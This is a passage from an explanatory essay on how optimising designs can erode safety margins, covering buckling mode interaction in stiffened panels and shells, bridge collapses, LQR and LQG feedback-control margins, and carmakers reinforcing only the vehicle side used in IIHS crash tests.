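| 66.7 | 1.50 | 51 | 51 |
| 70 | 1.43 | 56 | 42 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 65 | 32 |

If the tube must not buckle in either mode, the best width is 66.7 mm, where the two buckling loads are equal. At any other width, the tube resists one mode more than it needs to, and the designer could change the width to increase its resistance to the other. Both buckling constraints are therefore active at the optimum, in the sense of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Early designers of light structures turned this into a rule and assumed from the start that a structure is lightest when several kinds of failure occur at the same load.

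Optimisation programs do the same to stiffened panels, which are thin sheets with ribs along their length. In 2000, Lillico, Butler and colleagues noted in *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel* that optimising an aircraft panel for its initial buckling load typically makes the local and overall buckling loads almost equal. Other requirements can make the two loads differ. If the aluminium came only in 2 mm sheets, for instance, the tube would have to be 50 mm wide, and overall buckling would occur at a much lower load than local buckling.

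### How the two modes interact

When a slightly bent tube carries a load, the wall on the inside of the bend takes more compression than the wall on the outside, so it ripples first. A rippled wall resists further compression less well than a flat one, so the tube bends more easily, which compresses the inner wall further. Bending and rippling bring each other on in this way when their ideal buckling loads are close. If those loads are far apart, one mode has hardly begun when the other reaches its limit.

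The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter published the first general theory of how imperfections affect buckling in 1945, as Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, recounts. The simplest equation of this kind describes a single buckle that grows as the load rises:

(1 − s)ξ − ξ² = s·e

Here s is the load as a fraction of the ideal buckling load, ξ is the size of the buckle and e is the size of the imperfection. The first term is the structure's resistance to moving sideways, which falls to zero as s approaches 1. The second term is the resistance it loses as the buckle grows. The right-hand side is the sideways push that the load exerts because the structure is not straight.

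For a given load, the left-hand side is largest when ξ = (1 − s)/2, where it equals (1 − s)²/4. The structure can balance the load only if this is at least s·e, so the highest load it can carry satisfies

(1 − s)² = 4se

With e = 0.01, this becomes s² − 2.04s + 1 = 0, and the smaller solution is s = 0.82. An imperfection of 1 per cent therefore removes 18 per cent of the ideal load, while one of 0.1 per cent removes 6 per cent and one of 10 per cent removes 46 per cent. For small imperfections the loss is about 2√e, so halving it requires an imperfection one quarter the size. The imperfection percentages are measured on the scale that makes the coefficient of ξ² equal to 1, and their equivalent in millimetres depends on the structure.

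An ordinary column bows left as easily as right, so an equation for its bow alone has no ξ² term. The term arises when bowing combines with ripples in the walls. Whichever way a rippled tube bows, it adds compression to one of its walls and makes the ripples there grow. The one-mode equation is therefore a simplified model of a bow and ripples that develop together.

### Thompson's thesis and the replies to it

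J. Michael T. Thompson, a structural engineer at University College London, drew a general warning from this in *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* (1972) and, with Giles Hunt, in *Dangers of Structural Optimization* (1974). He argued that raising the ideal buckling load as far as possible brings the buckling loads of different modes closer together, and that the modes can then interact and make a structure unstable even when each mode alone is harmless. Small imperfections then remove much of the gain, a loss that a designer who compares only ideal loads cannot see.

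A column built up from slender bars, like a radio mast, can bow as a whole, or its long bars can bow between their joints. Neither mode alone makes the column sensitive to imperfections, but according to Byskov the combination does, especially when their buckling loads are equal or the bars buckle first. Thompson and Hunt calculated this sensitivity by treating each length of bar as separate from the next. Byskov allowed for the bars' continuity across the joints and found the column less sensitive than they had.

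The other standard example is a model column that the Dutch engineer Arie van der Neut analysed in 1969. It has two flat plates, called flanges, and webs that only hold them apart. Each flange can carry more load after it ripples, and the column as a whole neither gains nor loses resistance as it bows. Van der Neut nevertheless found that the column could be sensitive to imperfections when rippling and bowing combine.

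The outcome depends on the ratio of the two ideal loads. If a rippled flange has half its original stiffness, the value Lillico and colleagues assumed for the skin of their panel, then the column's overall buckling load also halves once both flanges ripple.

- If the flanges ripple at 40 per cent of the original overall load, the column can carry a little more, up to 50 per cent, before it bows.
- If they ripple at 80 per cent, the weakened column is already carrying more than it can support, and it collapses at once.
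- If they would ripple only at 150 per cent, the column bows first, while the flanges are still flat.

Koiter and Kuiken refined the analysis in 1971 by letting the size of the ripples vary gradually along the column, since ripples grow most where the column bends most. Byskov considers their results very accurate for both small and fairly large imperfections. Koiter, Kuiken and later researchers confirmed that van der Neut's column can be sensitive, neutral or insensitive to imperfections, depending on the ratio. Optimisation is dangerous here because it tends to lead to a ratio near 1.

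Byskov points out that the "naive" design with equal buckling loads may still be the best one after the loss of strength, so Thompson's argument does not show that designers should avoid it. An 18 per cent loss would reduce the strength of the 66.7 mm aluminium tube from 51 to 42 kN, but the 60 mm version has an ideal load of only 41 kN, before any loss of its own. The wider tube is therefore still the stronger choice, although rating it at 51 kN would be a mistake.

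Early estimates of the loss were sometimes too high. In 1973 Viggo Tvergaard calculated that imperfections considerably weakened a wide stiffened panel. Srinivasan Sridharan later found that the calculation overestimated the panel's sensitivity. Tvergaard had left out a term proportional to the fourth power of the ripples' size, which represents the extra resistance a plate gains as its ripples deepen.

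The same problem arises when buckling coincides with another kind of failure. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) studied a square column fixed at its base and free at the top in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*. The designer chooses the column's width and the strength of its metal, and the cost is proportional to strength times volume. A naive optimisation sets both the buckling load and the crushing load equal to the design load.

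If a column leans by 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees, the researchers' simpler formula predicts that it carries about 55 per cent of its design load if it is 20 times as long as it is wide, and about 67 per cent if it is 10 times as long as it is wide. Their fuller formula gives lower values because it also accounts for compression reducing the metal's resistance to bending.

In this problem, though, a wider column of weaker metal is harder to buckle than a narrower column of stronger metal with the same crushing load and cost. When Kouhia and colleagues minimised cost and sensitivity together, the optimum always used the weakest metal allowed, which gave the stockiest column. This result depends on the assumption that price rises in proportion to strength. In an aircraft, where weight matters more than the price of metal, the wider column would be a poor choice.

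### Tests of optimised panels

Stiffened panels are common in long-span bridge decks, ships, offshore platforms and aircraft. In *Local–global mode interaction in stringer-stiffened plates*, Wadee and Farsi (2014) modelled a panel in which local buckling alone is strongly stable and overall buckling alone is weakly stable, but the two combined make the panel highly unstable. The predicted loads and shapes agreed closely with two laboratory tests from the 1970s.

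Butler's group at the University of Bath compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed (Butler, Lillico and colleagues, 2001, *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*). The panels had three geometries and followed two design philosophies. The group designed them with VICONOPT, an optimisation program that relied on ideal buckling loads. The testing machine shortened each panel by a controlled amount instead of applying a fixed load, so the researchers could follow the panel's behaviour even while its resistance was falling.

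All five panels showed significant interaction between buckling modes at final failure. The most worrying failures were violent and unpredictable, and combined overall bending with buckling of the stiffeners. These failures could occur even when the first ripples in the skin had pushed the panel in the opposite direction, so a designer could not rely on the ripples to predict which way the panel would fail.

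For their 2000 tests, Lillico and colleagues set VICONOPT to let the skin between the stiffeners buckle at 60 per cent of the panel's 69 kN design load, rather than requiring the panel to stay flat up to that load. This kept the local buckling load well below the overall one. They assumed that buckled skin had half its normal stiffness. To allow for imperfections, they also required the panel to survive an initial bow of one five-hundredth of its length, about 1 mm, in either direction.

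The resulting panel was 539 mm long, with four stiffeners on a skin 1 mm thick. VICONOPT predicted that it would carry at least 68.3 kN if it bowed in the direction that adds compression to the skin, and at least 71.3 kN if it bowed the other way. The researchers then made a more detailed computer model using the metal's measured properties, and tested four copies of the panel.

| Panel | Part that the bow compresses more | Load at which the skin rippled (kN) | Failure load, detailed model (kN) | Failure load, measured (kN) |
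|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Skin | 37.0 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| B | Skin | 37.0 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| C | Skin | 41.0 | 65.4 | 74.0 |
| D | Stiffeners | 46.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 |

All four panels carried 4 to 12 per cent more than the design load, although their skins rippled at little more than half their failure load. The detailed model's predicted failure load was 9 to 12 per cent too low for panels A to C and about 2 per cent too high for panel D. The model assumed a 1 mm bow in every panel, but panels A and B were more bent than panel C.

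The models were less successful at predicting how the panels would fail. The detailed model predicted a combination of skin ripples and overall bending for all four panels. Panels C and D did fail this way, but panels A and B failed through a local buckle at a free edge. After failure, panel A could carry 14 per cent less load. Panel D, the strongest of the four, lost the most capacity, at 68 per cent. Under a fixed weight, even panel A would have collapsed.

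Lillico and colleagues also thought VICONOPT's good agreement with the tests might be partly coincidental. The program assumed a gentler loading pattern than the testing machine applied, but it used a stricter definition of failure, and the two differences roughly cancelled. The tests on four copies of one design support this way of designing panels, but they provide little evidence of how well it works for other shapes.

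Panels are difficult to test when several buckling modes lie close together. Peeters, Pagani and colleagues (2022), in *Buckling test of stiffened panels*, optimised panels so that several buckling modes and outright failure all fell within 10 per cent of the lowest buckling load. Loading these panels until they buckled would have risked destroying them, so the researchers measured how each panel vibrated as the load rose. Compression lowers a panel's natural frequency, which would reach zero at the buckling load, so they could estimate that load from tests at lower ones. They made three panels, set each up twice and repeated the test three times per set-up. The results agreed well with their computer model. The method does not show how suddenly a panel will collapse after it buckles.

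### Knockdown factors for shells

Thin cylinders, such as rocket bodies and fuel tanks, are more sensitive to imperfections than most panels. When engineers began testing them for aircraft in the late 1920s, some buckled at only 10 per cent of the theoretical load, according to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020). Even cylinders meant to be identical gave very different results. In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers traced most of the discrepancy to small errors in shape.

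This sensitivity comes from the geometry of a plain cylinder, which gives it many modes with nearly the same buckling load, rather than from optimisation. Byskov therefore distinguishes such shells from structures in which a designer has brought the buckling loads together. However, an optimiser can increase the sensitivity. In calculations for cylinders with lengthwise stiffeners, Byskov and John Hutchinson found that interaction between the local and overall modes made the shells even more sensitive.

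Engineers deal with the problem by multiplying the theoretical buckling load by a knockdown factor, a number less than 1 that they set near the bottom of the range of test results. For a plain cylinder under end compression, NASA recommends

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = (1/16)√(r/t)

where r is the cylinder's radius, t is its wall thickness and e is here the base of natural logarithms. The formula applies when r/t is below 1,500. It gives a factor of 0.58 when the radius is 100 times the thickness, 0.32 at 500 times and 0.22 at 1,000 times.

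This margin adds considerable weight. The theoretical buckling load of a cylinder is proportional to the square of its wall thickness. If a cylinder with a radius of 1 m needs a 2 mm wall in theory, it needs about 3.2 mm with the knockdown factor, or 59 per cent more metal. A knockdown factor corrects only the predicted strength, and designers apply a separate safety factor to the loads.

The formula is based on about 200 compression tests from 1928 to 1960, and many of those cylinders were less accurately made than modern ones. NASA reports that in careful recent tests, cylinders often carry 70 to 90 per cent of the theoretical load. If a manufacturer could justify a factor of 0.8, the wall in the example could be 2.24 mm thick, about 30 per cent thinner than the standard formula requires.

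The 2020 guidance offers three approaches. The standard factors suit early design work. A semi-empirical method combines Koiter's theory with simpler formulas and allows higher design loads for cylinders that are less sensitive to imperfections, such as those with stiffeners or internal pressure. The most demanding approach is a detailed simulation that includes the measured errors in shape, or the worst that the manufacturer expects. Designers must check the simulation against tests, aiming for agreement within 10 per cent. Engineers used such simulations for the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, making the structure lighter than the standard factors would have allowed and letting the shuttle launch in stronger winds.

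Although NASA has relaxed some knockdown factors, it has tightened the one for cylinders with closely spaced stiffeners. Its 1968 guidance recommended 0.75, while the 2020 edition recommends 0.65, the lowest value in the tests it considers. Even so, stiffened cylinders generally buckle at higher loads than plain ones of the same mass and are less sensitive to imperfections. In research on carbon-fibre cylinders, some laminates arranged for the highest buckling load were more sensitive to imperfections than ordinary ones, but designers can also arrange the fibres to raise the buckling load and reduce sensitivity together.

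If the same 35 per cent reduction is applied to every stiffened cylinder, an optimiser still selects the design with the best theoretical load for its weight, even if imperfections would weaken that design most. The formula for plain cylinders at least penalises thinner walls. To account fully for sensitivity to imperfections during optimisation, a designer has to calculate their effect on each candidate, as Lillico and colleagues did approximately for their panels.

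### The box-girder bridge collapses

Between 1969 and 1971, four large steel bridges failed during construction. All were built from box girders, which are long hollow beams made from thin stiffened plates. The Fourth Danube Bridge in Vienna buckled in November 1969 but did not fall. Part of the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed in June 1970, killing four people, and part of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne collapsed that October, killing 35. A bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz collapsed in November 1971, killing 13.

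These collapses all involved thin plates in compression and came just as Thompson and others were warning about optimised structures, but the official inquiries did not blame optimisation. At Milford Haven, crews were extending a span outwards when its weight buckled a plate inside the girder above a pier. At Koblenz, a gap in the stiffeners at a welded joint left a short length of plate unsupported.

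In Melbourne, one half of a span was higher than the other, so workers weighed the higher half down with concrete blocks, and a plate buckled. The span fell after they removed bolts to flatten the buckle. The Royal Commission into the collapse blamed the designers for a structure with too little margin and the contractors for an unusual method of erection.

The bridges are therefore weak evidence for Thompson's thesis. Designers used thin plates partly to save steel, which left less reserve for mistakes, but nobody showed that equal buckling loads caused any of the collapses. A more direct lesson is that a design adequate for traffic loads can still fail during construction, because a half-built girder carries forces in places where the finished bridge may not.

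After the Milford Haven collapse, the British government appointed a committee under the physicist Alec Merrison to review box-girder design. Its rules limited how far plates and stiffeners could depart from their intended shape, and required designers to allow for those imperfections and for the stresses that welding leaves in the steel.

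## Feedback controllers: one optimum with guaranteed margins and one without

Optimal feedback controllers show that optimisation does not always remove margin. One standard type has a large guaranteed margin, although its specification does not require one. A closely related type, which minimises the same kind of objective with less information, has no guaranteed margin.

A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures how a machine (called the plant) is behaving and calculates commands to correct it. If the plant responds differently from the designer's model, the corrections may be too strong, too weak or too late. A small disturbance may then grow instead of dying away, which means the loop formed by the controller and the plant is unstable.

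### Gain margin and phase margin

The gain of a loop is the factor by which it multiplies a signal that travels around it once. The gain margin is the range of factors by which this gain can differ from its calculated value before the loop becomes unstable. Such differences are common. For example, an aircraft's control surfaces become more effective as it flies faster, which raises the gain.

The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain is 1. At one cycle per second, 60 degrees is a delay of a sixth of a second. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) gives 30 degrees as the usual minimum.

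### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) assumes that the controller can measure the plant's full state, meaning every quantity, such as position and velocity, that determines how it will move next. For a plant with linear equations, state x and command u, it minimises the total over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where Q sets the penalty for deviations and R the penalty for control effort. The best command is a fixed weighted sum of the components of the state.

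The mathematician Rudolf Kalman showed that, with a single command, the optimal loop satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. Here L is a complex number whose size is the loop's gain and whose angle is its phase shift. The loop is on the verge of instability when L = −1, because a signal then sustains itself as it goes round. Kalman's inequality keeps L at least a distance of 1 from that point, outside a circle that crosses the real axis at −2 and 0. As Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, point out, this guarantees both kinds of margin:

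- Changing the gain moves L along a straight line through 0. If L is at −2 or beyond, only halving the gain or more can bring it to −1, and no increase can. The loop therefore tolerates any factor above one half.
- Where the gain is 1, L lies at a distance of 1 from 0 and at least 1 from −1. In the closest case the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

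*Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to plants with several commands. The guarantee saves designers work because it applies to every plant that meets the assumptions. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR with another type of aircraft controller and finds that both have equally large margins in the case it tests. But only the LQR's margins are guaranteed at all the other flight conditions a production design must cover.

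### Doyle's counterexample

Few real controllers can measure the full state, so linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (LQG) adds a Kalman filter to estimate it. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the real plant and corrects the model's state whenever the predicted measurement differs from the actual one. The controller then applies the LQR's weighted sum to the estimated state. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), this combination gives the lowest possible average cost.

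Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount that the method had produced some disappointing designs by 1975. In one simulation, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle concluded that LQG guarantees no margins.

Doyle proved this with a plant that has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

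rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w

measurement = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The number m is how strongly the plant responds to commands, and the design assumes m = 1. The objective is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, x₁ and x₂ grow exponentially.

If the controller could measure both variables, the optimal command would be u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The loop would be stable whenever mf is greater than 2. Since f is always more than 4, the loop would stay stable if m fell to one half or rose without limit, which matches the LQR guarantee.

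The LQG controller applies the same f to the estimates of x₁ and x₂. Its filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in the predicted measurement, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Whether the loop is stable now depends on a fourth-degree equation, whose constant term must be positive:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The gain factor m must therefore be less than 1 + 1/(df). When q and σ are both 1, f and d are both 4.24, so the upper limit is 1.056. Another condition on the same equation gives a lower limit of 0.92. The loop becomes unstable if the plant responds 6 per cent more strongly or 8 per cent more weakly than expected, and it tolerates only about 9 degrees of extra lag.

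Larger values of q and σ make the controller more aggressive and reduce the margin further. If both are 10,000, a 0.01 per cent increase in the plant's response destabilises the loop. Smaller values hardly help, because f and d cannot fall below 4, so no choice of q and σ gives an upper limit above 1.0625.

The filter causes the trouble because it predicts the effect of each command assuming that m is 1. When m differs, every command creates an error in the estimates, which distorts the next command. In the stability condition, the large quantities df and mdf cancel exactly only when m is 1, much as the contributions of the antenna's rings cancelled only with exact weights.

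In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) call their own similar example contrived, but they also construct a version in which the plant is stable without control and the optimal loop is still fragile. MacMillan and McCuller calculated LQG controllers for a practical problem, aligning the mirrors in the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, and all of them had thin phase margins, below 10 degrees.

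### Why the objective does not protect the margin

Doyle's controller lies strictly inside the range of stable controllers, not on an active constraint. The average cost there has zero slope with respect to the controller's gain, like the cost of pipe insulation at its best thickness. But a zero slope does not determine how narrow the minimum is, and the cost of Doyle's loop rises to infinity within 8 per cent of the optimal gain on one side and 6 per cent on the other.

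The LQG objective averages over random noise but is calculated with a single, exact value for the plant's gain, so a controller gets no better score for tolerating a wider range of gains. The LQR objective does not include gain errors either. LQR's guaranteed margin is a by-product of combining a quadratic cost with measurements of the full state, and the guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate part of the state.

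Other changes to the setting can also weaken it:

- **Nonlinear plants.** Tsitsiklis and Athans, in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, proved that the same margins hold for many nonlinear plants, provided that the controller measures the full state, the command enters the equations linearly and the penalty on it is quadratic.
- **Control at intervals.** A digital controller acts at separate moments. Lee and colleagues give an example in which an LQR of this kind tolerates a gain increase of less than 2√σ, where σ is now the penalty on control effort. If σ is 0.0001, that is less than 2 per cent. The example is severe, because the uncontrolled state at least doubles between one command and the next.
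- **Safety limits.** *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) finds the best regulator among those that always respect a set of safety constraints. The standard margins do not automatically carry over to it, so the paper provides a separate design with certified margins.

Even where the phase margin is guaranteed, it is measured in degrees, and the delay it allows may be very short. In Doyle's plant with full measurement and q equal to 1, the LQR tolerates a delay of 0.27 seconds. When q is 1,000,000, the phase margin rises to nearly 90 degrees, but the loop reacts so fast that a delay of 0.0016 seconds destabilises it.

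### Restoring the margin

Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise. Engineers developed this into loop transfer recovery, which *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes as one of several methods from the 1980s that aim to "restore" the margins lost in LQG. The designer assumes that a strong, fictitious disturbance enters the plant together with the command. The filter then relies more on the measurements and less on its model of how the plant responds to the command.

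The table applies this to Doyle's plant, with q and σ equal to 1. The costs are calculated for the real disturbance and a gain of exactly 1.

| Disturbance assumed in the filter design | Gain factors tolerated | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| The real one | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| At the command only, intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| At the command only, intensity 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.5 | 27 |
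| At the command only, intensity 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.0 | 600 |

The last design nearly recovers the LQR's lower limit, but few engineers would use it because its cost is 600 times the optimum. The fictitious disturbance also has to enter in the right place. Strengthening the disturbance in Doyle's specification, which acts on both variables, makes the margin smaller.

Adding margin sacrificed less performance in the LIGO study. The controller's sensor noise disturbs the mirrors and reduces the distance at which the observatory can detect colliding neutron stars. MacMillan and McCuller minimised a weighted sum of the relevant noise, subject to a cap γ on the peak of the loop's response. This cap ensures a phase margin of at least about 1/γ radians, or 45 degrees when γ is 1.27.

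Tightening the cap raised the noise. With the same phase margin as the observatory's hand-tuned controller, the optimised controller could still cut the loss of detection range by a factor of about ten. These are calculated results for one of LIGO's many control loops, but they suggest that an optimiser can outperform an expert without giving up margin if the margin is included in the optimisation problem.

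The cap comes from robust control, a field that grew out of the failures of LQG. Its best-known method, H∞ control, minimises the largest response across all frequencies instead of the average response. Designers can use it to guard against the worst error in a stated set, as the robust counterpart does for trusses. MacMillan and McCuller did not use H∞ control alone because it does not minimise average noise.

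A thin margin also makes it harder to learn a controller from data, because small errors in the estimated plant matter more. In Lee and colleagues' version of Doyle's example, σ is both the penalty on control effort and the intensity of the measurement noise. The expected extra cost from imperfect knowledge is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5), where N is the number of experiments. If σ falls a hundredfold, the learner therefore needs 1,000 times as many experiments to keep the extra cost the same, even though the sensor is more accurate.

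### Sensitivity to the controller's own coefficients

Controllers designed to tolerate errors in the plant can be sensitive to small changes in their own coefficients. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples from H∞ and related methods in which tiny changes of this kind made the loop unstable. Rounding in a computer or later adjustment by an engineer could cause such changes.

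In their first example, the optimiser maximised only the upper gain margin. The loop tolerated 3.5 times the nominal gain, but a 0.08 per cent drop in gain destabilised it. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, blamed the objective. The plant is unstable on its own, so the loop needs a minimum gain as well as a maximum, and the optimiser had raised the upper margin at the expense of the lower one. They instead maximised the smallest distance between L and −1, which the LQR keeps at 1 or more. The new controller tolerated gain factors from 0.75 to 1.50 and changes of up to 14 per cent in all its coefficients.

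Moreira and Basilio also found that Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure could greatly exaggerate fragility. For a magnetic suspension system, it gave a tolerance of about 10⁻¹³ per cent, while the true figure was 6.6 per cent. The measure divides the smallest destabilising change by the combined magnitude of all the coefficients, the largest of which was about 8 × 10¹⁷. Almost all of that change was in a coefficient of 1,468, which had to change by 80 per cent. But the first example was fragile by either measure. Its original controller tolerated changes of only 0.04 per cent.

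Engineers disagreed about how general the problem was. In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila argued that it was already well known, came from poorly chosen examples, and would go away with a different objective or implementation. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all three points. In *Optimal controllers are fragile*, Afolabi (2003) went further and argued that constrained optimisation makes such instability intrinsic. Moreira and Basilio's replacement controller is evidence against a claim this broad, since it is optimal for its own objective and tolerates substantial errors.

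The LQR guarantee also excludes errors in individual coefficients, because it covers only changes that affect the whole command. In Doyle's plant with full measurement, the loop is unstable if the coefficient of x₂ exceeds that of x₁ by more than 1. With q equal to 1, both coefficients are 4.24, so the x₂ coefficient can rise by 23 per cent on its own. With q equal to 1,000,000, both are about 1,002, and raising the x₂ coefficient alone by 0.1 per cent destabilises the loop, although the loop would remain stable if both rose equally by any amount.

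Designers can include this kind of error in the optimisation. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (Li, Shakouri and Camlibel, 2025) does this for controllers calculated directly from noisy measurements of an unknown plant. Its method searches for the coefficients with the largest guaranteed tolerance for such errors, while keeping the loop stable for every plant that could have produced the data.

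## Cars designed to pass stated crash and fuel tests

Engineers who design for a published test can produce the same pattern as an optimiser given a few load cases, because strength or fuel economy that the test does not measure adds cost without improving the result. There are long records of this for US crash ratings and European fuel figures, since researchers later measured cars under conditions that the original tests left out.

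### The small overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first frontal test, introduced in 1995, 40 per cent of the car's width hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h). By 2012 nearly every new model earned a good rating. Yet IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars were small overlap crashes, in which only a front corner hits something.

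In August 2012 IIHS added a test for small overlap front crashes. The driver-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier 5 feet (1.5 m) tall at 40 mph. The barrier often misses the strong lengthwise beams at the front of the car, so the occupant compartment and other parts have to absorb most of the energy.

In the first results, two of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). Small SUVs did worse in May 2013, when only one of 13 earned a good rating and one an acceptable rating (*11 of 13 SUV models do badly in crash tests*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2013). Buyers could not have seen these differences in the older test's results, because almost all new cars had received the same rating.

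A good rating can help sell cars. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) found that 158 US dealers sold 267 Volvo S60s in the week before its good result and 376 in the week after, a rise of 41 per cent. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the week before was slow. Among dealers who gave figures for four weeks, S60 sales were only 16 per cent higher than three weeks earlier. But those dealers' total Volvo sales fell by 10 per cent over the same period, so the S60 probably benefited.

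Carmakers responded quickly to the test. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned good ratings, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

### Reinforcement limited to the tested version or side

Some of the changes covered only what IIHS normally tested. The institute usually tests the best-selling body style of a pickup truck. In 2015 it tested Ford's F-150 with a crew cab, which has four full doors, and rated it good. After people questioned whether the smaller extended cab was as strong, IIHS tested that too and rated it marginal. The extended cab's crash test pushed the steering column nearly 8 inches (20 cm) towards the driver and the brake pedal at least 10 inches (25 cm). IIHS (2015) found that Ford had added steel parts to the front frame of the crew cab but not the extended cab.

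IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed each into the barrier on the passenger side. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed parts of the car into the occupant compartment.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Passenger side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure |
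| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked the same, but much more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked the same, but much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Visibly different, 10 inches (25 cm) more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Visibly different, 13 inches (33 cm) more intrusion |

Four of the seven had a clearly weaker passenger side. The ratings alone overstate the problem, because the Encore lost its good rating when the dummy's head slid between two airbags, not because its structure was weak. The small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests, or could come from the steering wheel and pedal mountings, which brace the driver's footwell in any car.

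The study included no earlier versions of these models, so it does not show whether their passenger sides had become weaker or had just not improved. Drela's airfoils, by contrast, were compared with the original and had more drag at some untested conditions.

### Cost, ignorance or tuning

Ignorance of the risk is the least likely explanation for these designs. IIHS researchers published their findings on small overlap crashes in 2009, three years before the small overlap test began. Engineers who had just strengthened a car's left corner must have known that the right corner could also hit a tree.

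Cost and time are more plausible explanations. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had dealt with the crew cab first because that version made up 83 per cent of F-150 retail sales. Fortune (2015) reported that the company planned to add the steel to all its 2016 models. Strengthening the driver's side first would also make sense for a company that cared only about saving lives, since every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to do this in the short term if it let them improve more vehicles quickly.

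The test clearly influenced what carmakers did first. Automotive Fleet reported in 2012 that the president of IIHS thought most carmakers designed their vehicles to do well in the existing frontal tests. In the 2016 study, IIHS also ran its older, 40 per cent overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both earned good ratings. Other countries run that test on cars with the steering wheel on the right, so a carmaker that sells worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The RAV4 was thus strong on both sides in the older test but weak on one side in the small overlap test, which nobody had been running on both sides. Two cars are too few to prove that testing caused this difference, but cost alone would not predict it.

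Deliberate tuning and limited budgets are compatible explanations. A company that can afford to strengthen only some of its cars will start with those that earn a rating. Crash results show which parts a company strengthened, but establishing its motives would require internal documents or testimony.

### After passenger-side ratings began

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017 and required a rating of acceptable or better for its top 2018 award. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten were good, one acceptable and two marginal. None was rated marginal or poor for structure. The improvement cannot be measured exactly, because these were different vehicles from the SUVs in the earlier study and carmakers had known for 16 months that such ratings might come.

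Some cars were still weak on the passenger side. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reported that Ford had reinforced the driver's side of its Escape SUV for 2017 but not the passenger side, which earned a poor rating in 2018. By 2023 nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both sides, and in 2024 the institute merged the two ratings into one.

IIHS bases some ratings on video and data that carmakers submit from passenger-side tests. It allows this when a car already has a good driver-side rating, and it checks some of the submissions with its own tests (IIHS, 2017).

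### Whether the crash tests saved lives

Cars tuned to the driver-side test seem to protect drivers better on the road. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes. They allowed for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11 per cent for acceptable vehicles and 5 per cent for marginal ones, though the 5 per cent reduction was not statistically significant.

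The benefit is probably larger in small overlap crashes, but US crash records do not identify these crashes. If they accounted for a quarter of the deaths and the stronger structures helped only there, a 12 per cent reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 48 per cent in small overlap crashes. However, carmakers often improve airbags and seat belts in the same redesign, and the study did not separate the effects of these improvements from those of the structural changes.

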